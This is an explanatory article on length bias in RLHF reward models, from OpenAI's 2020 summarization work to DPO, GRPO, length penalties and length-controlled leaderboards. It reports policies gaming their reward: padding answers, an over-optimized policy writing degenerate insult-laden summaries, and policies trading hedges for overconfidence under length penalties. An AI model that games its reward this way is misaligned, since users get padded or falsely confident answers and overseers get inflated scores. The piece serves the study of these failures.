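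The edit test is harder to explain this way. Averaging out labelers' slips should make a reward model prefer real improvements more often than a single labeler does, but on shortening edits it preferred them less often. The edits are therefore better evidence of a bias in the model than the agreement tables. The two results are compatible if the model used length as a rough guide when it could not judge the content well. It could then pick the longer summary about as often as labelers collectively would, yet choose wrongly on the pairs where the shorter one was better. *Loose lips sink ships*, a later paper, reports a strong correlation between score and length in another reward model.

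Length was still a small part of what the reward model had learned. If it had resembled labelers only in leaning towards longer summaries, it would have agreed with them on about 51 percent of the larger baseline's TL;DR pairs. It agreed with them on 69.7 percent, nearly as often as two labelers agreed with each other. (ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, agreed with labelers on 56.9 percent of these pairs, the same as always picking the longer summary. On news, ROUGE agreed with them on 55.2 percent, and picking the longer summary on 62.4 percent.) But the reward model still favoured longer summaries among the feedback policy's own, which already ran close to the length limit.

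Labelers in 2019 had strongly preferred copied text. In 2020 they preferred it only slightly, as did researchers, who chose the more heavily copied of the smaller baseline's summaries 62.3 percent of the time (standard error 4.1 points). A plausible reason is that a weak model makes mistakes when it rewords, so copying is a sign of accuracy. The preference shrank for the larger baseline and again for the feedback policy, as expected if that is the reason. It also disappeared on news, but this is weaker evidence because the news summaries come from a different dataset.

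### Doubled titles and needless questions

For the last set of tests, the researchers built pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be clearly better. The table shows how often each reward model scored that one higher.

| Meant to be better | Meant to be worse | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| original summary | same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| first three sentences | the same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
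| post's title | title of another post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| post's title | same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| reference summary (r/tifu only) | reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| reference summary | first two sentences | 71.0% | 73.8% |
| reference summary | first three sentences | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| reference summary | three random sentences | 69.5% | 59.5% |

Both models almost always detected when a summary swapped the roles of people in a story or belonged to a different post. A test based only on word overlap would miss a role swap.

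Repeating a title makes a summary longer without adding information, so this is the paper's cleanest test of length. The larger model preferred the doubled title about 42 percent of the time, and the smaller one 15 percent. Adding a third copied sentence to the first two also made the larger model much less likely to prefer the reference. The third sentence may contain something useful, so that result could reflect coverage as well as length. Still, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on three of these eight tests, and all three involved padding or extra copied text.

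The question test had the opposite result. Writers on r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories, aren't asking for advice, so "What should I do?" misrepresents their posts. The smaller model preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time.

This may have come from the training data. About two thirds of the TL;DR posts concern relationships, and many of those end by asking for help, while only about 7 percent come from r/tifu. Labelers were also asked to consider whether a summary served the same purpose as the post. A closing question therefore usually made a summary better, and the smaller model seems to have learned to favor one without learning when it is appropriate. For the three randomly chosen TL;DR posts that the paper prints with ratings, all six summaries by the feedback policies contain a closing question, which was appropriate because all three posts asked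 for advice. Summaries of r/tifu posts would be a better test of whether the policies had learned to add a question regardless of the post.

In *on learning to summarize* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist asked why labelers could not just mark the bad words. Someone who sees a false place name objects to that name, but a single judgment of the whole text leaves the reward model to infer what was wrong. Marking words would probably have helped with the needless question. It would help less with a summary that leaves out the main point, because there is no word to mark. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, OpenAI's approach makes most sense if people cannot judge quality word by word.

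### Pushing the policy too far

All these tests used text written by people or ordinary models, or simple alterations of it. Training pushes a policy toward whatever text scores highest, which may be nothing like the text in these tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines over-optimization as what happens when optimizing a proxy for the real goal first improves the real outcome and then makes it worse.

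To see when this happened, the researchers trained policies with different KL penalty weights against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had about three quarters as much training data as the final one. Halving the weight from 0.10 to 0.05, for example, increased the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the references.

Light optimization produced summaries that labelers liked better than before. With further optimization, the reward model predicted continued improvement, but labelers' actual preference fell short of the prediction. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so higher scores went with worse summaries. OpenAI reported that the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human references. Beyond that level, the reward model had very few good human summaries to guide it.

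The paper prints eight summaries from a policy that had drifted 250 nats from the baseline. Over 48 tokens, this means the policy gave each token of its output, on average, about 180 times the probability the baseline would have given it. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, at 14 nats, the factor was about 1.3.

One of the posts is by an athletic 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics and wonders if he is too old. A more ordinary summary in OpenAI's post muddles his worry, ending "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" According to the over-optimized summary, he "stubbornly postponees" the hobby for logistical reasons, which harms his fitness "both personally and academically". It ends with an obscene demand to change an unnamed policy, followed by "pls". This summary has 34 words, twice as many as the 17-word reference.

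The researchers called these summaries "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies", but noted that they still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The policy used the same template for all eight posts, and every summary contains "???", the phrase "negatively effecting", the misspelling "thoght" and the word "dumbass". All are 30 to 34 words long, while the references for the same posts range from 15 to 64 words.

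Each summary ends with a plea resembling the "What should I do?" that the smaller reward model overrated. The plea may be an exaggerated version of a cue that usually marked a good summary, though this is only a guess. The insults are harder to explain, since labelers are unlikely to have rewarded them. Labelers had probably seen almost nothing like this text, so the reward model had never learned to give it a low score.

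A high KL divergence is not harmful in itself. The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the supervised baseline writes N summaries and the reward model picks one. At the same average reward, labelers rated these summaries about as highly as PPO's, even though the PPO policies had a higher KL divergence from the baseline. Over-optimization also occurs with metrics that aren't learned, such as ROUGE. When the researchers used best-of-N sampling to maximize ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

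### Why quality peaks

Human votes are too expensive to trace this curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They could then measure the true score, by the gold model's standard, as often as they liked. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and $a$ and $b$ for constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning was close to

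$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The gain peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$ and returns to zero where $\log d = a/b$. These two values of $d$ differ by a factor of $e$, so a policy loses its entire gain once its KL divergence reaches $e^2$ (about 7.4) times its value at the peak. The constants depend on the reward model and the task, so the formula doesn't show where the peak was in the 2020 experiment. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which delays the decline.

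Gao and colleagues used length to illustrate why the score eventually falls. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping. They had seen this happen with very long answers in other experiments. In 2020 the 48-token limit prevented it, which may be why the over-optimized policy gained reward through odd phrasing instead.

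Length is unlikely to be the whole cause of over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

The KL penalty may also do less than its role in the 2020 experiment suggests. In the gold-model experiments, the true score depended on how far a policy had moved from the initial policy, with or without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

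The other remedy is to collect new labels on what the policy has learned to write. The 2020 team added about 17,600 comparisons before training its final reward models, and about half were between two summaries from policies trained against the earlier reward model. None came from the policy at 250 nats. Gao and colleagues estimate that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each round, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score if the constants don't change between rounds.

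Their estimate treats the gold model's choices as correct by definition. They note that it leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what people want. New labels can teach a reward model to reject gibberish, but they cannot correct a bias towards longer text that the labelers share.

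## Length pressure in the training of chat models

The 2020 policies had to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and labelers could check each summary against the post. But a chat model can reply with one word or several pages. Someone judging its answer to a medical question usually has no source text to compare it with, and may know too little to notice a mistake or a gap. Chat requests also vary much more than summarization tasks, so a good length for one answer would be far too long for another.

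The training data for chat models reflect this variety. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured text lengths in OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons and in a dataset of assistant replies from Anthropic. The preferred text was only slightly longer on average in both, at 37.9 tokens against 35.2 for summaries and 79.6 against 75.7 for replies. But the preferred replies had a standard deviation of 74 tokens, nearly as large as their average, compared with 13.9 for the preferred summaries. A policy trained on the replies can therefore write much longer answers without leaving the range of lengths it was trained on.

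### OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's verbosity

When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT that November, it listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company attributed these problems partly to bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". It also blamed over-optimization, which it called well known, citing its own 2020 summarization paper and the study of reward-model scaling by Gao and colleagues.

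The training followed the same steps as the summarization project. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these. For the comparisons, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It repeated the whole process several times.

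Trainers ranking chat answers often had to go by appearance, as OpenAI's phrase "look more comprehensive" suggests, whereas a labeler rating a summary's coverage in 2020 could check the post for missing information. The announcement also says that there was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI gave as one reason it was hard to stop the model from writing plausible but incorrect answers. The lack of a source of truth also makes padding hard to penalize, since a trainer who cannot verify an extra paragraph cannot easily tell whether it adds anything.

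The repeated phrases may have the same cause as the smiling characters in the 2019 experiments, since trainers also ranked alternatives for one text at a time.

OpenAI did not say how much longer the answers had become, how strongly trainers preferred length, or how much each cause contributed. Outside researchers later measured these things on open models.

### How much of the reward came from length

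In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and PPO policies on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions, which OpenAI collected for a question-answering model. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations with synthetic preferences. A language model wrote both replies in each pair and was prompted to make one of them worse. The policies started from supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta.

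| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The WebGPT labelers favored longer answers about as much as OpenAI's summarization labelers, who chose the longer of two summaries from the same supervised baseline 54 to 57 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the WebGPT pairs did not all come from one model. Even a modest preference was enough to make answers 2.3 times as long without a tight length limit.

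To produce the last row, the researchers sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. They measured how much PPO had raised the average reward $\bar r_b$ within each bucket $b$, then averaged the results, weighting each bucket by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}}\big)}{\sum_b n_b}.$$

On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82, but the average rise within buckets of similar-length answers was only 0.02. Nearly all the improvement came from a shift to longer answers, which the reward model already scored higher.

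This calculation has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of news summaries, because answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length on WebGPT and Stack. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with policies trained under a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens. The shares not explained by length were then 15, 57 and 19 percent, so the basic result held. Stack's share may be higher because its starting model already wrote answers close to the length limit. All these percentages are based on the reward model's scores, so they do not show how much of the improvement a human reader would have credited to length.

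For a test closer to that question, the researchers threw out the reward model and used a formula in its place:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is 1 for an answer of the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter than that. Twelve simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, then compared each policy with the supervised baseline on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives each system's win rate and average length in tokens.

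| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight baseline answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts the standard error is about 2 points, so the first two rows are practically tied. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on thousands of human choices did no better than a rule that only counted tokens.

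The last two rows are evidence against the judges simply favoring longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the systems in those rows wrote longer answers than the policy in the second row but won less often. The researchers hypothesize that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so a policy that has to write more adds description instead. In that case, longer answers can be better, as they sometimes were in 2020. But the WebGPT policy with the learned reward used almost twice as many tokens as the one with the formula, for a gain of at most a couple of points.

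Singhal and colleagues write that earlier projects, including WebGPT and the 2020 summarization work, had noticed outputs getting longer but "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". This criticism is unfair to the 2020 researchers, who had tried to correct for length.

### Why reward models rely on length

Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each pair during training. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. Where it was large, the longer answer nearly always had the higher score. In the great majority of pairs that the model got confidently wrong, people had preferred the shorter answer. The models thus seem to have learned to use length from a fairly small set of easy pairs, then applied it where it gave the wrong result. OpenAI's larger 2020 reward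 model may have done something similar when it undervalued edits that shortened summaries.

Balancing the preference data by length gave mixed results. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The best result was on Stack, where a policy trained on the balanced data averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat the standard PPO policy 57 percent of the time. This suggests that training can improve answers without making them longer when there is something besides length to learn from the data.

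Another idea is to combine several reward models in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each model five times. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: TL;DR summaries, assistant replies, and news summaries scored on whether the article supported them.

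The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed in which new outputs they scored highest. When two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, their top choices differed more than half the time for both TL;DR and assistant replies. A policy trained against a single reward model can exploit errors specific to that model. Combining models made this harder, especially when they had different pretraining.

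A simple formula shows what combining models cannot fix. Suppose model $m$ scores an output as the sum of its quality $q$, a bonus $g$ for each token of length $\ell$, and an error $\epsilon_m$ of its own. The average over $M$ models is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m = q + g\,\ell + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\epsilon_m.$$

Adding models shrinks the last term if their errors are independent, but it does not change the bonus for length. Similarly, collecting more labels does not remove a bias that the labelers share.

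Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. Summaries became too verbose when models were trained for quality and too short when they were trained for factual accuracy, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. The pressure on length therefore depends on the reward. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to make a false one. The 2019 policy had reduced the same risk by copying whole sentences.

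### Longer answers under newer training methods

Chat models can also be trained on human comparisons without PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$ as the reward, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ the starting model, and adjusts the policy until this reward predicts people's choices.

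Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons and on Anthropic's assistant replies. On both datasets, the policy's outputs were on average about twice as long as the texts it was trained on, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. For TL;DR, that average is well above the 48-token limit used in 2020. Outputs were longer with a smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the reference model.

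Repeated rounds of preference training can make answers even longer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, began with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose answers averaged 901 characters. DPO on 10,000 existing comparisons raised the average to 1,409. Four rounds followed in which the policy wrote two answers to each of 5,000 new prompts, a model picked the better one, and DPO trained the policy on the picks. The average reached 1,709 characters when an external reward model picked the answers, and 2,412 when the policy's own implicit reward was used instead. OpenAI also alternated between sampling and training in 2020, but people labeled every new batch and could have rejected summaries that were getting worse. In the four later rounds, a model made the picks, and the policy was trained on any bias in them.

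Length growth has continued with recent models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The prompts came from a public collection of people's comparisons between chatbots. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of difficult chat requests, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

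### Penalties for length

The most direct remedy is to subtract something from the reward for every token. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the output's length in tokens, and work out what this does to DPO. With $y_w$ as the preferred output and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss becomes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\rho(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\rho(y_l|x)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)\right].$$

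The penalty has a plus sign in front of $\alpha|y_w|$ because the added terms attribute part of the labeler's choice to length, which leaves the policy less to learn from a pair in which the longer output won. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one of the values Park and colleagues used for assistant replies, a pair whose winner is 100 tokens longer has a weight of 0.27 in the first training step, and a pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73. Without the penalty, both weights would be 0.5.

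In the exponential formula for the ideal policy introduced earlier, the penalty multiplies each output's probability by $e^{-\alpha|y|/\beta}$, apart from a constant. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each additional token makes an output about 10 percent less likely relative to the others.

In the experiments, penalized policies wrote only slightly more than the supervised baseline. When GPT-4 compared outputs with the preferred texts in the data, the penalized policies won about as often as ordinary DPO policies. A fairer comparison is with policies that a large $\beta$ had kept equally short. The penalized policies' win rates were higher than theirs by close to 20 percent on assistant replies and 15 percent on TL;DR. The penalized policies had also moved further from the starting model. Keeping a policy near its starting point limits length, but it also limits other improvements.

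*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss uses an output's probability so that length has less influence. It reports better performance with outputs 10 to 40 percent shorter.

Such corrections have been less effective in repeated training. When Kim and colleagues added Park and colleagues' term to their four rounds with an external reward model, answers shrank only from 1,709 to 1,613 characters. A penalty on the reward itself brought them to 1,689. Their own method, which doesn't target length, produced answers averaging 1,187 characters. They used a language model to infer which qualities, such as clarity or conciseness, had decided people's original choices. They then kept the mix of these qualities constant from round to round by telling the policy which qualities to aim for.

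Length penalties can also stop a policy from learning. In Singhal and colleagues' PPO experiments, subtracting a length penalty kept the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. Rescaling the rewards cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 128 tokens with almost no loss in the judges' preference, but it made the policy worse on the other two datasets. Rescaling had also shortened summaries in the 2024 replication of the TL;DR work.

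Li and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in subtraction, because a subtracted penalty rewards a short answer however bad it is. In their tests, policies with subtracted penalties quickly learned to be brief and did badly at the task, whatever weight the penalty had. They multiply instead. With $\ell$ for an answer's length and $\bar\ell$ for the average length in its group, the new reward is

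$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

At their setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75 percent of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60 percent. Doubling the length from the average lowers the reward by about 0.14 for a good answer with $R = 0.9$ but by only 0.015 for a poor one with $R = 0.1$, so shortening a poor answer gains little. Because length is measured against the group's average, the policy is not penalized when a question needs a long answer. The table shows the results for chat.

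| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| with ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| with rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| with ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| with rescaled rewards | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

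The larger model did slightly better with rescaled rewards than with ordinary training, and its answers were about half as long. For the smaller model, ordinary training nearly tripled the length of its AlpacaEval answers and lowered its score. These are strong results for the method, but they come from automatic benchmarks and two models of one family.

Researchers can also correct for length while training the reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, trained small reward models to help choose training data. They sampled a more even mix of pairs in which the longer response won and pairs in which the shorter one won, and they subtracted a multiple of the length difference inside the loss. As printed, however, their formula for using the model subtracts the same amount again. Training has already fitted this corrected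 score to people's choices, so a flexible enough model could learn to cancel the penalty. The more even sampling does not have this problem.

### Reward models that penalize long answers

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, most of them close to the best available, on grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. They used these problems because a correct solution can be padded without becoming wrong. For each problem, they had a Llama model write a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a padded version of the correct one, which averaged 171, 184 and 477 words respectively.

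They then checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with a short correct solution and then with a padded version of it. Padding should not change this rate, since correctness matters more than style, but it made a significant difference for all five models. An older model, based on the DeBERTa network, did no better than chance with the short solutions and much better with the padded ones, because it favored longer text. Several newer models favored shorter text, so padding a correct solution made them more likely to score a short wrong one above it.

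Fein and colleagues could reduce both biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over padded solutions and over short ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. Writing $p$ for this direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ for the activations on a new text, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$, and computed the score from what remained. This narrowed the gap between padded and short solutions, and the models' accuracy on the short ones did not suffer.

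The findings seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues. Their policy doubled the length of its answers while training against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models in this test. The developers of that model's family had selected data to remove the preference for verbosity. But a reward model could penalize padding in a solved math problem, where the extra text adds nothing, and still reward longer replies to open-ended requests, where extra text is often useful.

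*Reward Bias Substitution* offers a more general explanation. A typical correction takes a fixed set of texts, estimates how much the score rises with length on that set, and subtracts the estimate. This removes the link between score and length on those texts, but training moves the policy towards other texts, where the link may be different. The paper proves that no measurement on the fixed set, even one that includes the true quality of every text, can distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or one that shifts the pressure to another feature. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the output of a policy trained on the corrected reward.

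### Confidence, flattery and formatting

The early OpenAI papers anticipated that labelers would take shortcuts and prefer longer text, and that policies would exploit a reward model's mistakes. The researchers did not test whether labelers favored a confident tone, flattery or attractive formatting, and the summarization task gave them little opportunity to do so. The summaries were a few lines of plain text with no user to flatter, and labelers could check confident claims against the post.

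Park and colleagues mention as background that users often rate a well-formatted, eloquent answer more highly even when it is less helpful. Training on such a preference can produce formulaic answers, like those of the assistants in Eisenstein and colleagues' work.

Fein and colleagues measured the effect of confidence directly by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. All five reward models significantly favored a plain wrong answer over the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Removing a single direction from the activations helped with this bias, as it had with length. It did not work well for flattery or for the reward models' tendency to favor the writing style of particular language models. Those biases seem to depend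 on more complicated combinations of features.

Correcting for length can make overconfidence worse. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with Fein and colleagues' paper, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using the same Skywork reward model as Li and colleagues. The paper tested penalties of 0, 4 and 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds each. The penalty shortened answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

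Fein and colleagues' results suggest that leaving out hedges is an easy way to make up for the length penalty, because it saves tokens and also raises the score from a reward model biased against hedging. Some of the lost accuracy could instead come from having less room to work out an answer, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations. The experiment also subtracted the penalty from the reward, a method that Li and colleagues criticize. Li and colleagues' main chat results give only scores and lengths, so it remains unclear whether a multiplicative penalty avoids the problem.

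Few researchers have looked for such side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and finds that none reports enough evidence to show it removed a bias without overcorrecting or moving it elsewhere. It recommends training or selecting outputs with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different policies, then reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside accuracy.

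## Correcting for length and style when chatbots are compared

Judges on public chatbot leaderboards may prefer a system only because its answers are longer, the same problem OpenAI had in 2020. In 2024 the maintainers of two leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, used similar regressions to estimate which system judges would prefer if the answers were equally long.

### A language model as the judge

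AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions. The chatbot under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo then estimates the probability that the chatbot's answer is better. The chatbot's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much a model's AlpacaEval win rate depended on length by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50 percent against itself by definition. When they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3 percent of the time against its ordinary answers. When they asked it to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, it won 22.9 percent of the time.

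Their correction is a logistic regression with three parts. With $z_m$ for the tested model's answer to instruction $x$ and $z_b$ for the baseline's, it is

$$P(z_m \text{ beats } z_b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s_m} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The $\theta$ terms are the models' strengths. In the length term, $s_m$ is the standard deviation of the length difference and $\phi_m$ measures how much a length advantage helps this model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already much longer than its rival gains little from extra length. The last term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The 2020 regression had no such term, so its estimate of the length effect was more likely to include strength on certain inputs.

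Removing the length term and averaging the predictions over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right].$$

A model still scores 50 against itself, and two models' win rates against each other still add up to 100. Dividing the win rate by length would not preserve these properties. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each instruction once and then fitted the other terms separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the scores of older ones.

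The table shows win rates in percent under the three kinds of prompt, before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

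The correction made Mixtral's score almost independent of the prompt, but Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points when asked for detail. That remaining gain may be legitimate, because a detailed answer may contain more useful information.

Models with short answers rose on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8 to 30.2 percent and climbed 20 places. A version of Mistral trained with DPO, whose answers were 28 percent longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9 to 30.0 percent and lost 8 places. The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues considered this consistent with such models having exploited the judge's preference for length. Some large changes in rank came from small changes in score. Guanaco-13B fell 12 places when its score changed by half a point, because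 scores near the bottom of the board are close together.

The researchers also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across the 38 models on both boards, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive.

The result is also slightly odd, because the Arena did not yet correct for length, so its ranking still reflected any human preference for long answers. If correcting GPT-4's judgments for length brought them closer to that ranking, GPT-4 probably favored long answers more than people did.

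Agreement with the public is a limited standard. Dubois and colleagues called the Arena a "silver standard" and noted that its voters may attend to surface features more than to factual accuracy. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### The public as the judge

Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley and is now called Arena, lets visitors type any request and shows them answers from two anonymous models. Visitors vote for the answer that "best fits your needs", according to Arena's *How It Works*. The site turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each chatbot a single strength and is the same as OpenAI's 2020 formula without the length term.

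Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang put such a term back in August 2024, in a post for LMSYS, the group behind the site. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a regression with four style features: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With $f_{k,A}$ for the amount of feature $k$ in model A's answer, the regression is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right).$$

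The style-controlled ranking uses only the $\beta$ terms. Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes it relative, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one.

Before normalization, this length feature is nearly the same as OpenAI's. For two lengths $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b} = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{a}{b}\right),$$

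which is close to half the logarithm of their ratio when the lengths are similar. If one answer is 25 percent longer, the feature is 0.111 and half the log ratio is 0.112. The two part ways only for very unequal answers, where the Arena's feature levels off at 1 and the log ratio keeps growing.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If each feature was normalized in the usual way, to a standard deviation of 1, the longer of two otherwise evenly matched answers would win about 55 percent of the time, close to the rate among OpenAI's summarization labelers.

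The table shows some models' ranks before and after each correction. Models can share a rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

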